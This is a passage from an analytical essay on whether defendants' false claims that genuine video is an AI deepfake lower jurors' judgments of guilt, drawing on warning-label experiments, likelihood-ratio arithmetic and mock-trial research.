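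Who makes the claim and who hears it also matter. In Sudan in July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him, but later investigations showed it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement. Commenters distrusted the statement in 91.4 percent of them and accepted it in 1.9 percent. Many mentioned his reputation. Others argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and inside jokes, which was a better argument in 2023 than it is now. Ardol clearly didn't persuade these commenters, but popular comments aren't a random sample of the statement's readers, and some writers may just have disliked him.

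Sympathy for the person shown in a real video can lead people to doubt it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) describes an experiment in which people often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. A juror who admires the police might similarly be quick to doubt a real video of an officer beating a suspect.

Nobody seems to have rerun the American or German video experiment with viewers who are used to the video generators of 2025 and 2026. Both experiments predate the evidence that people have become more suspicious of footage, so the weak American results may be out of date.

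### From politicians to defendants

Jurors expect a defendant to deny the charge. In the robbery trial they will hear that he was at home whether or not his lawyer mentions AI, so what matters is how much the deepfake claim adds to an ordinary denial. Schiff and colleagues tested this once, in October 2021, using text. Most of the benefit came from the denial itself. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial did, and lowered belief in the scandal by a further 0.08. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference in belief came close.

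Blaming AI could add more to the effect of a denial when the evidence is a video. If a defendant says only that he was at home, jurors are left wondering who is in the video, and a deepfake claim offers an explanation. He could also say that the robber just looks like him, which doesn't require anyone to have faked the video and might be easier to believe. An experiment could measure how much the deepfake claim adds by having everyone watch the same video and hear the defendant deny the crime, with only half hearing him blame AI.

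In court, the other side can also reply. In one of the American text experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support, but that gain was only 0.08 standard deviations. The prosecutor can call the shop's manager to explain how he copied the file. Participants in the video experiments heard no such testimony. Jurors may trust the prosecutor less than they would a neutral fact-checker, though, because she is an opponent.

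Oppositional rallying, the only strategy that worked against video in the American experiments, requires an enemy to blame. A defence lawyer can sometimes point to one, such as a vengeful former partner or a detective with a grudge. This may persuade jurors more than arguing that AI can fake anything, because it identifies someone with a motive to fake the video. But this is a guess based on political experiments, where party loyalty probably explains part of the effect.

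A deepfake claim can also help a party even if it persuades no one, as in Pfefferkorn's police-brutality example. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on the International Criminal Court, lists delay among the other possible benefits.

Finally, jurors have to decide what the defendant did, not whether they support him. In the German experiment, five-sixths of the politicians' gain did not come from doubt about the video, and may have come from seeming defiant instead of ashamed. A defendant might win some goodwill that way too. How far doubt about a video lowers jurors' belief in his guilt is a separate question, which researchers have studied with faked confessions, as in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*.

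## How judgments of guilt change when people are told a video is fake

Step 4 of the argument is that doubt about a video lowers judgments of guilt. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, reports three experiments that asked people whether they believed a video was real and whether the person in it was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky mainly tested whether a warning stops a deepfake from influencing viewers. But in two of the experiments they also put the warning on a genuine video, much as a guilty defendant might call real footage a deepfake.

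### A real confession labelled as a deepfake

In April 2023, Clark and Lewandowsky showed 275 Americans a one-minute clip that looked as if it had been secretly filmed in a bar. An actor played John Carter, a fictional local government official who admits to taking a bribe. *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the same work, includes the script. Carter falls silent while a stranger walks past his table, then says he is pretty sure nobody can prove anything and that the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

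Some participants watched the clip with no warning. Others first read either a generic warning that deepfake videos exist or a specific warning that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A short explanation of deepfakes followed each warning. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, from -3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". They also explained their answers in their own words.

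Some participants saw a fake version, which the researchers made by replacing the first actor's face with another actor's. A control group saw the real clip with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words, so they had almost no evidence to judge by.

The table shows the results for each group of 34 to 48 people. The third column shows the share who rated Carter guilty, even if only "maybe", and cited the video as a reason.

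| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Guilty because of the video | Average rating of the video as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% | 0.33 |
| Real, generic warning | 1.49 | 82.1% | -0.18 |
| Real, specific warning | 1.29 | 65.8% | 0.97 |
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% | 0.27 |
| Fake, generic warning | 0.73 | 62.5% | 0.18 |
| Fake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.88 |
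| Control (words covered) | -0.29 | 10.4% | 0.00 |

Falsely labelling the real video as a deepfake lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 ("probably yes") to 1.29 (a little above "maybe yes"). This comparison most resembles a false deepfake claim, but Clark and Lewandowsky did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. They did test the drop from no warning to the generic warning, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large only about one time in 90 (p = .011). The further drop from the generic to the specific warning was well within the range of chance (p = .562).

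Judging from the other published statistics, the untested drop of 0.89 points is probably real too, but its margin of error is roughly 0.7 points, so the true drop could be from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. The share who thought Carter guilty because of the video fell from 35 of 39 people to 25 of 38, but the size of this fall is also uncertain because it rests on a difference of ten people.

The video still had most of its effect on guilt ratings when participants were falsely told it was fake. The real confession raised ratings 2.47 points above the control group's, and the specific warning reduced that increase by 0.89 points, or a little over a third.

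The third experiment, in September 2024, found a weaker effect. Clark and Lewandowsky showed 223 people in the UK a two-minute video in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, tells her followers that somebody saw her eating a burger. Participants rated whether they believed that. Calling the real video a deepfake lowered the average rating from 2.00 to 1.56. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight (p = .119). The share who believed it because of the video fell from 83.3 to 78.9 percent.

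But the label also failed to convince people that the real video was fake. The average rating of the video as fake rose only from -0.60 to -0.39, a difference well within chance. Because the label created hardly any doubt, the experiment provides little evidence about how doubt affects judgments of guilt, and is better read as a failure at step 3.

One clip may have been easier to doubt than the other. Palmer sits in a tidy kitchen and looks straight into the camera, and unwarned viewers leaned towards thinking the video real. The clip of Carter is dim and badly angled, and unwarned viewers leaned very slightly towards thinking it fake. Picture quality alone can affect credibility. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) laid a faint, drifting duplicate image over a genuine educational video, and viewers found the distorted version less credible although the presenter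 said the same things. The shop's security footage is more like the Carter clip than the Palmer one, so people might more readily accept a claim that it is a deepfake. But the two experiments also differed in country, year and the seriousness of the misconduct, any of which could explain the gap.

### Why a general warning lowered guilt

A defence lawyer can argue that a particular video is a deepfake, or only that AI can now fake anything. The specific and generic warnings roughly correspond to these two arguments. In the bribery experiment, the generic warning lowered guilt ratings by 0.69 points for the real video and 1.41 for the fake one, but it didn't make people think that either video was fake. The average rating of the real video as fake fell slightly, though not significantly.

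Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that a general warning changes how people interpret a video's content even if they aren't convinced it is a deepfake. They connect this to "generalized uncertainty", a broad loss of trust that earlier researchers had found after people learned about deepfakes. This is plausible, and people can respond this way without being inconsistent. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance that a video is fake from 2 to 20 percent still thinks it is probably real, but has a good reason to be less sure that Carter took the money.

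The order of the questions could also explain the result. The researchers seem to have asked about guilt before asking about the video. If so, people who got no warning judged Carter's guilt before anyone had mentioned deepfakes, and the question about the video then raised the possibility for them. This would make the groups' ratings of the video look alike even if the warning had created doubt earlier. Asking half of the participants about the video first would have tested this.

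For the real video, the average fell by 0.69 points after the generic warning, nearly as much as the 0.89-point drop after the specific one. The shares in the table differ more. Three fewer people judged Carter guilty because of the real video after the generic warning, and ten fewer did after the specific warning. A generic warning may make many people a little less certain, while a specific one may lead some people to stop relying on the video altogether. With fewer than 40 people in each group, this is only a guess, but it would matter to a lawyer choosing between the two arguments.

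Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that general warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot fake political videos but did make them distrust real ones. According to *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), a label on a particular video does not help people look closer and see the flaws for themselves, so it may work only if they trust whoever applied it.

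A label can also affect more than the item that carries it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people judge news posts that combined a claim with an image. Labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims, as intended. But it also made them more hesitant about true claims with AI-generated illustrations, and more likely to believe false claims shown with ordinary photographs. The labels showed how the images were made, but people used them to judge whether the claims were true. Jurors might similarly doubt that the robbery happened if they learned that a detective had sharpened the shop video with AI.

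Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings about deepfakes. Their advice would also be a reason for judges to avoid general cautions in jury instructions.

### Relying on a confession known to be fake

The fake videos bear on the opposite fear, that a fabrication will keep influencing jurors after someone has exposed it. In the first experiment, in November 2022, Clark and Lewandowsky gave 75 Americans the specific warning and then showed them the face-swapped bribery clip. Another 100 saw the control clip with the covered words. The warned group gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with -0.40 in the control group. In the warned group, 53 percent thought him guilty because of the video, compared with 12 percent in the control group.

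Even people who believed the warning gave much the same answers, so disbelief alone doesn't explain why the video still influenced judgments. Of the 75 people, 52 agreed that the clip was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the later experiments, among people who had seen a warning and called the clip fake, 21 of 47 still relied on the bribery clip and 15 of 30 still relied on the influencer's confession.

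There are several reasons to think these figures overstate the problem. To stay in the first experiment, people who saw the confession had to remember where Carter said the money was hidden. The researchers excluded 29 people for failing this check, probably all from the warned group, because the control clip hid the incriminating part. Someone who took the warning seriously and stopped listening would have failed. Even if all 29 were added back and counted as not relying on the video, the share who did would still be 38 percent, three times the control group's.

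People can also agree that a video is a deepfake without being sure of it. The average rating in the warned group was 1.27, close to "maybe yes", and a person who thinks the video might be real has some reason to keep using it. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the warning is right and, leaving the video aside, a 20 percent chance that Carter takes bribes. If the video is real, he is guilty, so her estimate of his guilt should be 44 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), more than double what it would be without the video. She would be right to give the confession some weight unless she was certain that it was fake.

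The set-up was also confusing. Carter is fictional, so participants had to imagine that he was a real official and that somebody had faked a video of him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some of the video's influence may have come from participants losing track of what they were meant to imagine, although nobody's written answers showed signs of this. A viewer might also have taken the confession as something that happened in the story, as in a film.

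Of the 52 people in the first experiment who accepted that the clip was a deepfake, 32 gave something about the video as a reason and 22 gave the warning. Yet in the second experiment, people who were not warned rated the real and fake bribery clips almost equally likely to be fake, at 0.33 for the real clip and 0.27 for the fake. The fake's flaws were apparently not obvious enough to notice without a prompt. Warned viewers seem to have looked for flaws, and some who saw the real clip may have found ones that weren't there.

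Fake videos can also harm opinions of politicians even when viewers doubt them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Some watched a fake video of Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters, or of the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigration. These viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches but still thought worse of the politicians. Fact-checks further lowered belief in the fakes but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although most of the damage faded within a week.

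In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) reported more encouraging findings from an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged politicians' reputations, but journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Both results concern reputations, which are weaker evidence about jurors than guilt ratings are.

### Why false information keeps its influence

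The continued influence effect is the tendency of information to keep shaping people's judgments after they learn that it is false. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes an experiment by Johnson and Seifert in which people read a report about a fictional warehouse fire. The report first attributed the fire to carelessly stored volatile materials, then withdrew that explanation. Readers acknowledged the correction but still used the withdrawn explanation when they answered questions about the fire.

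One proposed cause of this effect is that people build a mental model of what happened, in which each event has a cause. On this account, people keep blaming the volatile materials because ruling them out would leave the fire unexplained, which is uncomfortable. The effect is usually weaker when the correction supplies a different cause, such as arson, though it often doesn't disappear.

Another proposed cause is memory. People store both the claim and its correction, and the claim comes to mind easily while recalling the correction takes effort. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a 2024 review, adds that corrections tend to repeat the false claim, which makes it more familiar, and people may take familiarity as a sign of truth.

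*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested these accounts against each other with 435 people. Participants read a fictional report about a waterworks that had closed because of dead fish. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another then withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Half of the participants learned who was speaking before reading each statement, and the other half learned afterwards. After each statement, participants answered questions that measured how far the accusation had entered their understanding of the event.

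When people knew the source in advance, the accusation kept more of its influence if the accuser was credible and lost more if the corrector was credible. These two effects were about equally strong. Learning the source later made no difference. If people were only failing to recall the correction, later knowledge should have helped too, since participants had it well before the final test. The result therefore favours the mental-model account, but that account is incomplete because the researchers' measure of understanding did not explain all of the corrector's influence.

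In the bribery experiments, the warning came before the video, so people could have ignored the confession from the start without having to give up a belief they had already formed. Many didn't ignore it, perhaps partly because the video was all they knew about Carter's conduct, and rejecting it would have left them with no other account of what he did.

### A fabricated witness

In August 2026, Clark, Lewandowsky and three colleagues published two larger experiments on warnings in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 1,250 people in the UK for each experiment, with about 250 per group, roughly six times the size of the groups that saw the bribery video.

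Participants read a 399-word account of a fictional hit-and-run that injured a woman. A witness had seen a white car speeding away. A local politician, Christian Whittaker, appeared in the account only to complain about the state of the road and promise that the police would catch the driver. Most participants then watched a podcast clip, under a minute long, that the researchers had generated with AI. In it, a woman says she saw Whittaker at the wheel. Before watching, some read a warning that someone had flagged the clip as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". A control group read only the account.

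The accusation raised guilt ratings well above the control group's, whether or not people had read the warning. In the first experiment, the warning lowered ratings by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect.

Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the woman less believable. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British participants to trust the Indian accent less. Instead, participants found the Indian-accented woman more reliable, thought her less likely to be a deepfake and rated Whittaker as more guilty after hearing her. The researchers suspect that people notice the flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. Among people who got no warning, suspecting a fake was linked to lower guilt ratings when the accent was British, but not reliably when it was Indian. The warning worked equally well with both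 accents.

In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with past convictions for fraud. Introducing her as the socialite lowered guilt ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.5 for the warning.

The warning had less effect when the accuser had a bad reputation. It lowered judgments of guilt by about 0.3 standard deviations when she was a convicted fraudster, compared with about 0.7 when she was a doctor. Even with both the warning and the bad reputation, people gave the accusation about half the weight they gave it when it came from the doctor with no warning.

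This result is strange if people were reasoning only about the evidence. If the video is a deepfake, no doctor or fraudster accused Whittaker, so the character of the person on screen is irrelevant. Participants who accepted the warning might still have wondered whether the flag was wrong, in which case the accuser's reputation would matter a little. Spearing and colleagues think a gap in people's mental models may also explain why the accusation still influenced them. The account named no other suspect, so participants who rejected the video had no one else to identify as the driver in the crash. This explanation suggests that a deepfake claim about the shop video would work better if the defence could say who did rob the shop.

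The warning was about the video, but it also lowered trust in the voice-over that introduced the woman. Doubt about one item can therefore spread to others presented with it. If that happens in court, a deepfake claim could weaken both the footage and the shop manager's testimony about the camera. But it could also make jurors suspicious of everything the defence says.

### From a warning label to a defence lawyer

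In these experiments, the statement that a video was fake had no named source. People in the bribery experiments read that the video "has been identified and flagged", which Clark and Lewandowsky say looked like a notice from a social media platform. A platform, unlike a defendant, would have no stake in whether Carter was guilty. Hey and colleagues found that corrections from less credible sources work less well if people know the source when they hear the correction, as jurors always do. So a lawyer's claim that the shop video is a deepfake would probably lower judgments of guilt by less than the specific warning did.

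But a lawyer has advantages over a one-line notice. She can repeat the claim over several days, name someone with a motive to fake the video, and point to odd frames. She may also be able to wait until late in the trial to make the claim. Hameleers and Marquart found that false fact-checks lowered trust in a real political speech even when people read them three days after the video. Nobody has measured whether these advantages make up for her obvious interest in the outcome.

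The video was the only evidence against Carter and Palmer, and the podcast clip was the only evidence against Whittaker. This makes the guilt ratings sensitive to doubts about the recordings, because participants had no other evidence of guilt to rely on. The experiments are therefore closer to a trial in which the prosecutor has only a video than to one with other strong evidence.

A confession is also an unusual kind of video because it shows someone describing a crime, not the crime itself. A viewer who decides it is fake may still believe the story, for instance because it is easy to imagine officials taking bribes. Jurors who rejected security footage of a robbery could no longer rely on seeing the robber's face, and would have much less reason to keep believing the defendant was the robber.

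Participants also didn't have to apply the criminal standard of proof or defend their answers to other jurors in deliberation. They were asked only whether Carter was guilty of a crime, and people who answered "maybe yes" counted among the 65.8 percent who thought him guilty because of the falsely labelled video. A juror who thought a defendant was maybe guilty would have to acquit, so the percentages can't be treated as conviction rates. A drop in the average answer from "probably" to just above "maybe" could mean many lost convictions or very few, depending on how many people were sure enough to convict before they read the warning.

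## Whether doubt about a video changes the verdict

Step 5 of the argument is that doubt about a video makes jurors less likely to convict. How much doubt it takes to change a juror's vote depends largely on the rest of the evidence.

### The same doubt in a weak case and a strong case

The shop robbery can be turned into a small calculation with invented numbers. If the defendant is guilty, say there is a 0.5 chance that the camera would produce a clip showing a man with his face, since he might have worn a hood or turned away. If he is innocent, say the chance is 0.005, because the real robber would have to look very much like him. The clip is then 100 times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent. This number, the clip's likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the clip points to guilt.

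The defence lawyer now calls the clip a deepfake. One juror decides that if the defendant is innocent, there is a 0.05 chance that somebody framed him with a fake. Adding the 0.005 chance that the robber resembles him gives a 0.055 chance that an innocent man would appear in the clip. The likelihood ratio falls from 100 (0.5 / 0.005) to about 9 (0.5 / 0.055).

The juror multiplies the odds of guilt based on the other evidence by the likelihood ratio, then converts the result to a probability. If the other evidence makes guilt 20 percent likely, the odds are 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 25 to 1, a 96 percent probability of guilt. A ratio of 9 raises them to a little over 2 to 1, or 69 percent.

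| Chance of guilt from the other evidence | After the video, with no fear of a fake | After the video, with a 0.05 chance of framing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 69% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 97% |

Judges do not tell jurors what percentage counts as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If a juror must be 95 percent sure to convict, the deepfake claim changes her vote when the other evidence alone makes guilt about 16 to 68 percent likely. Below that range she would acquit even if she trusted the video completely, and above it she would convict despite her doubts. For a juror who needs 90 percent, the range is about 8 to 50 percent. The claim can therefore decide a case that rests mainly on the video but have little effect on one like *Belt*, where the police also had blood, DNA and an eyewitness.

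A 0.05 chance of framing is high, since it means an innocent man who appears in such a clip is ten times as likely to be there through a fake as through a resemblance. If the juror puts the chance of framing at 0.005 instead, the likelihood ratio is 50, and in the weak case the probability of guilt falls only from 96 to 93 percent. That drop could still change the vote of a juror who needs 95 percent to convict. A lawyer who says only that AI can fake anything gives jurors little reason to go as high as 0.05, but one who can point to an enemy with a grudge and the right software might persuade them to.

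A sharper picture would not help the prosecutor much. If nobody could mistake another man for the defendant, the 0.005 would drop to zero, but the juror would still worry that the video was fake, and the likelihood ratio would rise only from 9 to 10. The prosecutor would do better to reduce the 0.05 for a fake, for example by having the manager explain how he copied the file from the recorder.

Cheng (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*. He argues that jurors start with a rough idea of how often a given kind of evidence is forged. People accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, but they are warier of testimony because lying is easy. If anyone can make a passable fake video, jurors will have to base their trust in a video on the person who presents it. Cheng expects people to adjust as they learn about fakes, but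 he accepts that jurors who know little about them may trust recordings too much at first. They may not adjust by the right amount, though, and a false deepfake claim works by making them too suspicious of real video.

The other evidence also affects how likely the video seems to be fake. With the 0.05 figure, a juror in the weak case should put the chance that the clip is fake at 28 percent. In the strong case the chance is about 2 percent, because the defendant is probably guilty and the calculation assumes that nobody faked a clip of a guilty man. So experiments in which the video is the only evidence, like those with the bribery confession, probably exaggerate how much a deepfake claim would make jurors doubt the video when there is plenty of other evidence.

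This works only if the other evidence is independent of the video. Suppose the clerk picks the defendant out of a line-up, which is six times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. In the weak case, her identification would raise the juror's 69 percent to 93. But if she watched the clip before the line-up, she may have picked the face she saw on the screen, and she would have done the same if the clip was fake. Her identification would then add almost nothing, even if she was sincere.

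In Scotland, prosecutors must support the crucial facts of a criminal case with evidence from a second independent source. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) quotes a textbook that calls the country unique in keeping this as a general principle. The rule should keep some of the weakest cases, where a deepfake claim could most affect the verdict, away from juries.

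The calculation shows how much a consistent juror should change her mind, but real jurors do not multiply odds and may react much more or much less. In the hit-and-run experiments, for instance, a supposed witness's reputation still mattered after a warning that her video was a deepfake.

### A simulated war-crimes trial

The TRUE (Trust in User-Generated Evidence) project at Swansea University in Wales has come closest to observing how jurors deal with this problem. User-generated evidence means recordings made by ordinary people, such as phone videos of an attack, that lawyers later use in court. *Can deepfakes undermine justice?*, an article by the British public research funder UKRI, describes the project as the first systematic effort to find out whether deepfakes have eroded trust in such recordings. One of the project's aims was to learn whether worries about deepfakes play a decisive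 part in jurors' verdicts.

On 23 September 2023 the project staged and filmed a fictional trial in London. Sir Howard Morrison, a former judge of the International Criminal Court, presided, and experienced barristers argued both sides. The defendant was an invented Saudi air force pilot charged with intentionally attacking civilians in Yemen. The prosecution said that on 7 May 2018 he had bombed a street in the capital, Sana'a, and bombed it again while people were rescuing the wounded. The defence said he had carried out one strike, on the Presidential Palace rather than the street, when no civilians were there.

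The prosecution's main evidence was a real video posted on Twitter that appeared to show the second bomb landing as rescuers tried to pull an injured person from the rubble. The investigative group Bellingcat had checked the video, and one of its analysts, Nick Waters, testified as an expert and faced cross-examination. The judge at a 2021 mock hearing, described on the Global Legal Action Network's *Mock Hearings* page, had already ruled the same footage admissible.

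The researchers showed the film of the trial to mock jurors, transcribed their deliberations and analysed the language. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the juries generally accepted the video as authentic, largely because they trusted the expert. The juries mostly discussed whether the evidence proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, rather than deepfakes or manipulation. They also hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it could not testify.

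This offers limited reassurance to anyone who fears that jurors will see deepfakes everywhere, because the trial hardly tested a deepfake claim. According to Swansea University's account, the defence questioned whether a jury could rely on an online post by an unidentified person. The account mentions no claim that AI had made the video. The defence had little need for one, since the pilot said he had bombed somewhere else and could be innocent even if the video was real. The robbery defendant is in a different position because the shop video appears to show his face.

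Jenkins and colleagues do not report how many juries took part or how they voted. They also describe only one version of the trial, rather than versions with and without a deepfake claim, so their findings show what jurors talked about but not what changed their verdicts. Another limitation is that the deliberations took place before June 2025, and so before the video generator Sora 2 was released.

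The jurors' concern about not hearing from the person who filmed the video may be the most useful result. In *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, McDermott Rees and Hausknecht (2026) drew on the same kind of mock trial and on interviews with international judges. They found that people deciding cases cared about who had supplied a recording and whether that source might be biased, and wanted other evidence to support the recording. Cheng predicts roughly this for a world full of fakes, but it isn't evidence that deepfakes caused the concern. Jurors may always have disliked relying on someone they could not hear from, and the project had no jurors from before deepfakes for comparison.

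Courts once took a similar view of photographs. Cheng recounts that judges traditionally treated a photograph like a diagram, as an illustration of a witness's testimony that proved nothing beyond it. He thinks this was backwards, since people usually believed the witness because of the photograph. If fakes become common enough, the old rule will start to make sense.

This suggests that a defence lawyer might do better to argue that nobody knows who filmed a video than that AI made it. The lawyer would not have to make a technical claim or accuse anyone of faking the video, and jurors in the mock trial seem to have found the argument natural. It would work less well against the shop video, because the manager can testify about the camera and the file.

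In a separate online study, the Swansea researchers asked members of the public to judge a real video from the war in Syria. *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*, an earlier article by Jenkins and colleagues, reports that participants did not disbelieve the video by default. They looked at details such as background voices, the presence of a bystander and the technical quality of the recording, somewhat as a journalist would. This was sensible, though some of these details are easier to fake now that generators produce sound as well as pictures.

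### The experiment that is missing

No published simulated trial appears to have randomly varied whether jurors heard a deepfake claim. The warning experiments come closest, but their participants heard no lawyers, applied no standard of proof and gave no verdict. The Swansea trial had lawyers and a standard of proof, but no reported comparison of jurors who did and did not hear such a claim.

Research on related questions is also thin. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* describes limited work on handling allegations of deepfake evidence in digital forensics. *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2025), a review, found no research that directly examined whether AI-made material can distort people's memories or lead to false confessions. This gap matters for verdicts. Suppose the shop video is fake, but the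 police believe it and show it to an innocent man who was drunk that night. He might doubt his own memory and confess. The jury would then see a video and a confession that seem to support each other, although he confessed only because of the video.

Nobody knows whether, or by how much, a false deepfake claim lowers the conviction rate in a full trial. Nobody has tested the calculation's main prediction either, that the effect is large when the prosecutor has little evidence besides the video and small when she has a lot. An unsupported claim might even backfire if jurors take it as a sign that the defendant has no better answer. The prosecutor could encourage that inference by pointing out that the defendant never named anyone who might have faked the video.

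Researchers could test several of these possibilities at once by filming one robbery trial in four versions, with or without a deepfake claim and with or without strong supporting evidence such as the cash bag in the defendant's car. If jurors roughly follow the arithmetic, the claim should lower convictions noticeably when the case rests on the video and barely at all when there is strong supporting evidence. If it lowered them equally with and without that evidence, jurors would be treating the claim as a reason to distrust the prosecutor's whole case, much as the warning in the hit-and-run experiments reduced trust in the voice-over as well as the clip.

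The experiment would need about 350 people in each version, or 1,400 for all four, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in convictions from 70 to 60 percent. Showing that the fall is larger in one kind of case than in the other would take more people. Running an experiment of this size with a filmed trial would be expensive but feasible, since Spearing and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for each of their experiments. Researchers could add versions in which the defence names a suspected faker or the prosecutor replies to the claim.

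### When nobody disputes the footage

Jurors can also disagree about what a video shows even when everyone accepts that it is real. The best-known example comes from *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a US Supreme Court case about a police officer who ended a car chase in Georgia by ramming the fleeing driver's car. The crash paralysed the driver, Victor Harris, who sued. Eight of the nine justices concluded from the police video that no reasonable jury could accept Harris's claim that his driving had put nobody in danger.

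In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), the law professors Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested this by showing the video to 1,350 Americans. Most viewers agreed with the Court, but Black viewers, people on low incomes, and people who called themselves liberals or Democrats tended to be more favourable to Harris. All the viewers had watched the same footage, and nobody had suggested that it was fake.

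A deepfake claim might therefore matter most to jurors who have a reason to resist what a video seems to show. Someone who distrusts the police, for example, could seize on it in a case that depends on an officer's body camera footage. The robbery video leaves less room for interpretation because there are few innocent explanations for threatening a clerk with a knife, but jurors could still disagree about whether the blurred face is the defendant's.

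Averages can hide this kind of disagreement, which matters because American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. If a deepfake claim persuaded one person in 20, a survey would show a small effect, but a jury of 12 people chosen at random would have a 46 percent chance of including at least one such person. The other jurors may persuade that person to convict. If they don't, the judge usually declares a mistrial, and the prosecutor can try the case again.

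Disputing a video may also mean that jurors see it more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rewatching Videos of People Shifts How We Judge Them, Study Indicates* describes an experiment with a three-second clip from the television show *Cops*. In the clip, a police officer falsely tells a woman suspected of hiring a hitman that her husband has been killed, and she sobs and clutches the officer. People who watched the clip three times were more likely to think her guilty than people who watched it once.

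If the defence calls the shop video a deepfake, the prosecutor has a good reason to play it again, perhaps slowly, with the manager or an expert commenting on each part. The claim would then create some doubt about the video but also give jurors more time to watch a robber who looks like the defendant. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and a three-second clip of a woman crying is very different from a recording of a robbery. An experiment that plays the disputed video only once would miss the effect of replaying it.

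### What mock juries can and cannot show

Scottish law prohibits researchers from asking jurors in criminal trials what the jury discussed. A Scottish Government study of the jury system therefore used 64 mock juries. Each watched a film of a fictional rape or assault trial, deliberated for up to 90 minutes and returned a verdict. Half could choose only between guilty and not guilty, and the other half also had Scotland's third verdict, not proven.

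If mock jurors convict less often after a deepfake claim, the drop would be informative even if they are generally more lenient or harsher than real jurors, because researchers compare them only with other mock jurors. The effect may still be larger or smaller in a real courtroom.

Such experiments need many more participants when jurors deliberate, because a jury of 12 people gives only one verdict. Detecting a fall from 70 to 60 percent in jury verdicts would take about 350 juries, or 4,200 people, for each version of the trial. With 32 juries for each version, as in the Scottish comparison, researchers would reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a fall from two-thirds to one-third. They can learn more by also recording how each juror would vote before deliberation.

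The Scottish Government notes that even mock-jury studies that include deliberation sometimes allow very little time for it, and commonly use juries of only six to eight. Discussion could matter a lot for deepfake claims. *Trial by Social Media* describes an experiment with 12 groups of mock jurors, nine of which saw social media comments about the defendant. Hostile comments increased the number of guilty verdicts people gave before discussing the case, but the effect disappeared after discussion.

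The effect of a deepfake claim might fade in the same way. A juror who wonders whether the shop video is fake may hear another juror point out that the manager copied the file himself and that the police found the cash bag. But 12 groups are too few to show that discussion reliably removes a bias. Jurors also know that they should ignore a rumour from outside the trial, whereas they are entitled to consider an argument that a lawyer makes in court, and a confident juror who repeats that argument could persuade others.

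Mock jurors know that the case is fictional, which creates a particular problem for research on disputed videos. If the robbery footage was staged with actors, asking whether it is "real" is confusing. The Swansea researchers avoided part of this problem by using footage of an actual airstrike, though they invented the pilot. Other researchers could use security footage from a closed case that got little publicity, with the permission of the people in it.

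Some of the other weaknesses probably bias the results in a known direction. A short trial summary leaves out most of the supporting evidence, so the video matters more than it would in court and a deepfake claim should have more effect. Low stakes may reduce that effect, because a mock juror who is slightly worried that a video is fake can ignore the worry, while a real juror has to think about sending an innocent person to prison. Mock verdicts have no such consequences, although the Scottish Government says there is evidence that some mock jurors take the task very seriously.

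*Intimate partner rape*, a paper on how myths about rape affect verdicts, lists unrepresentative student samples among the usual criticisms of mock-jury research. Students may be more used to AI-generated video than the average juror, but it is hard to guess whether this makes them quicker to doubt a real recording or better at dismissing a baseless claim that it is fake.

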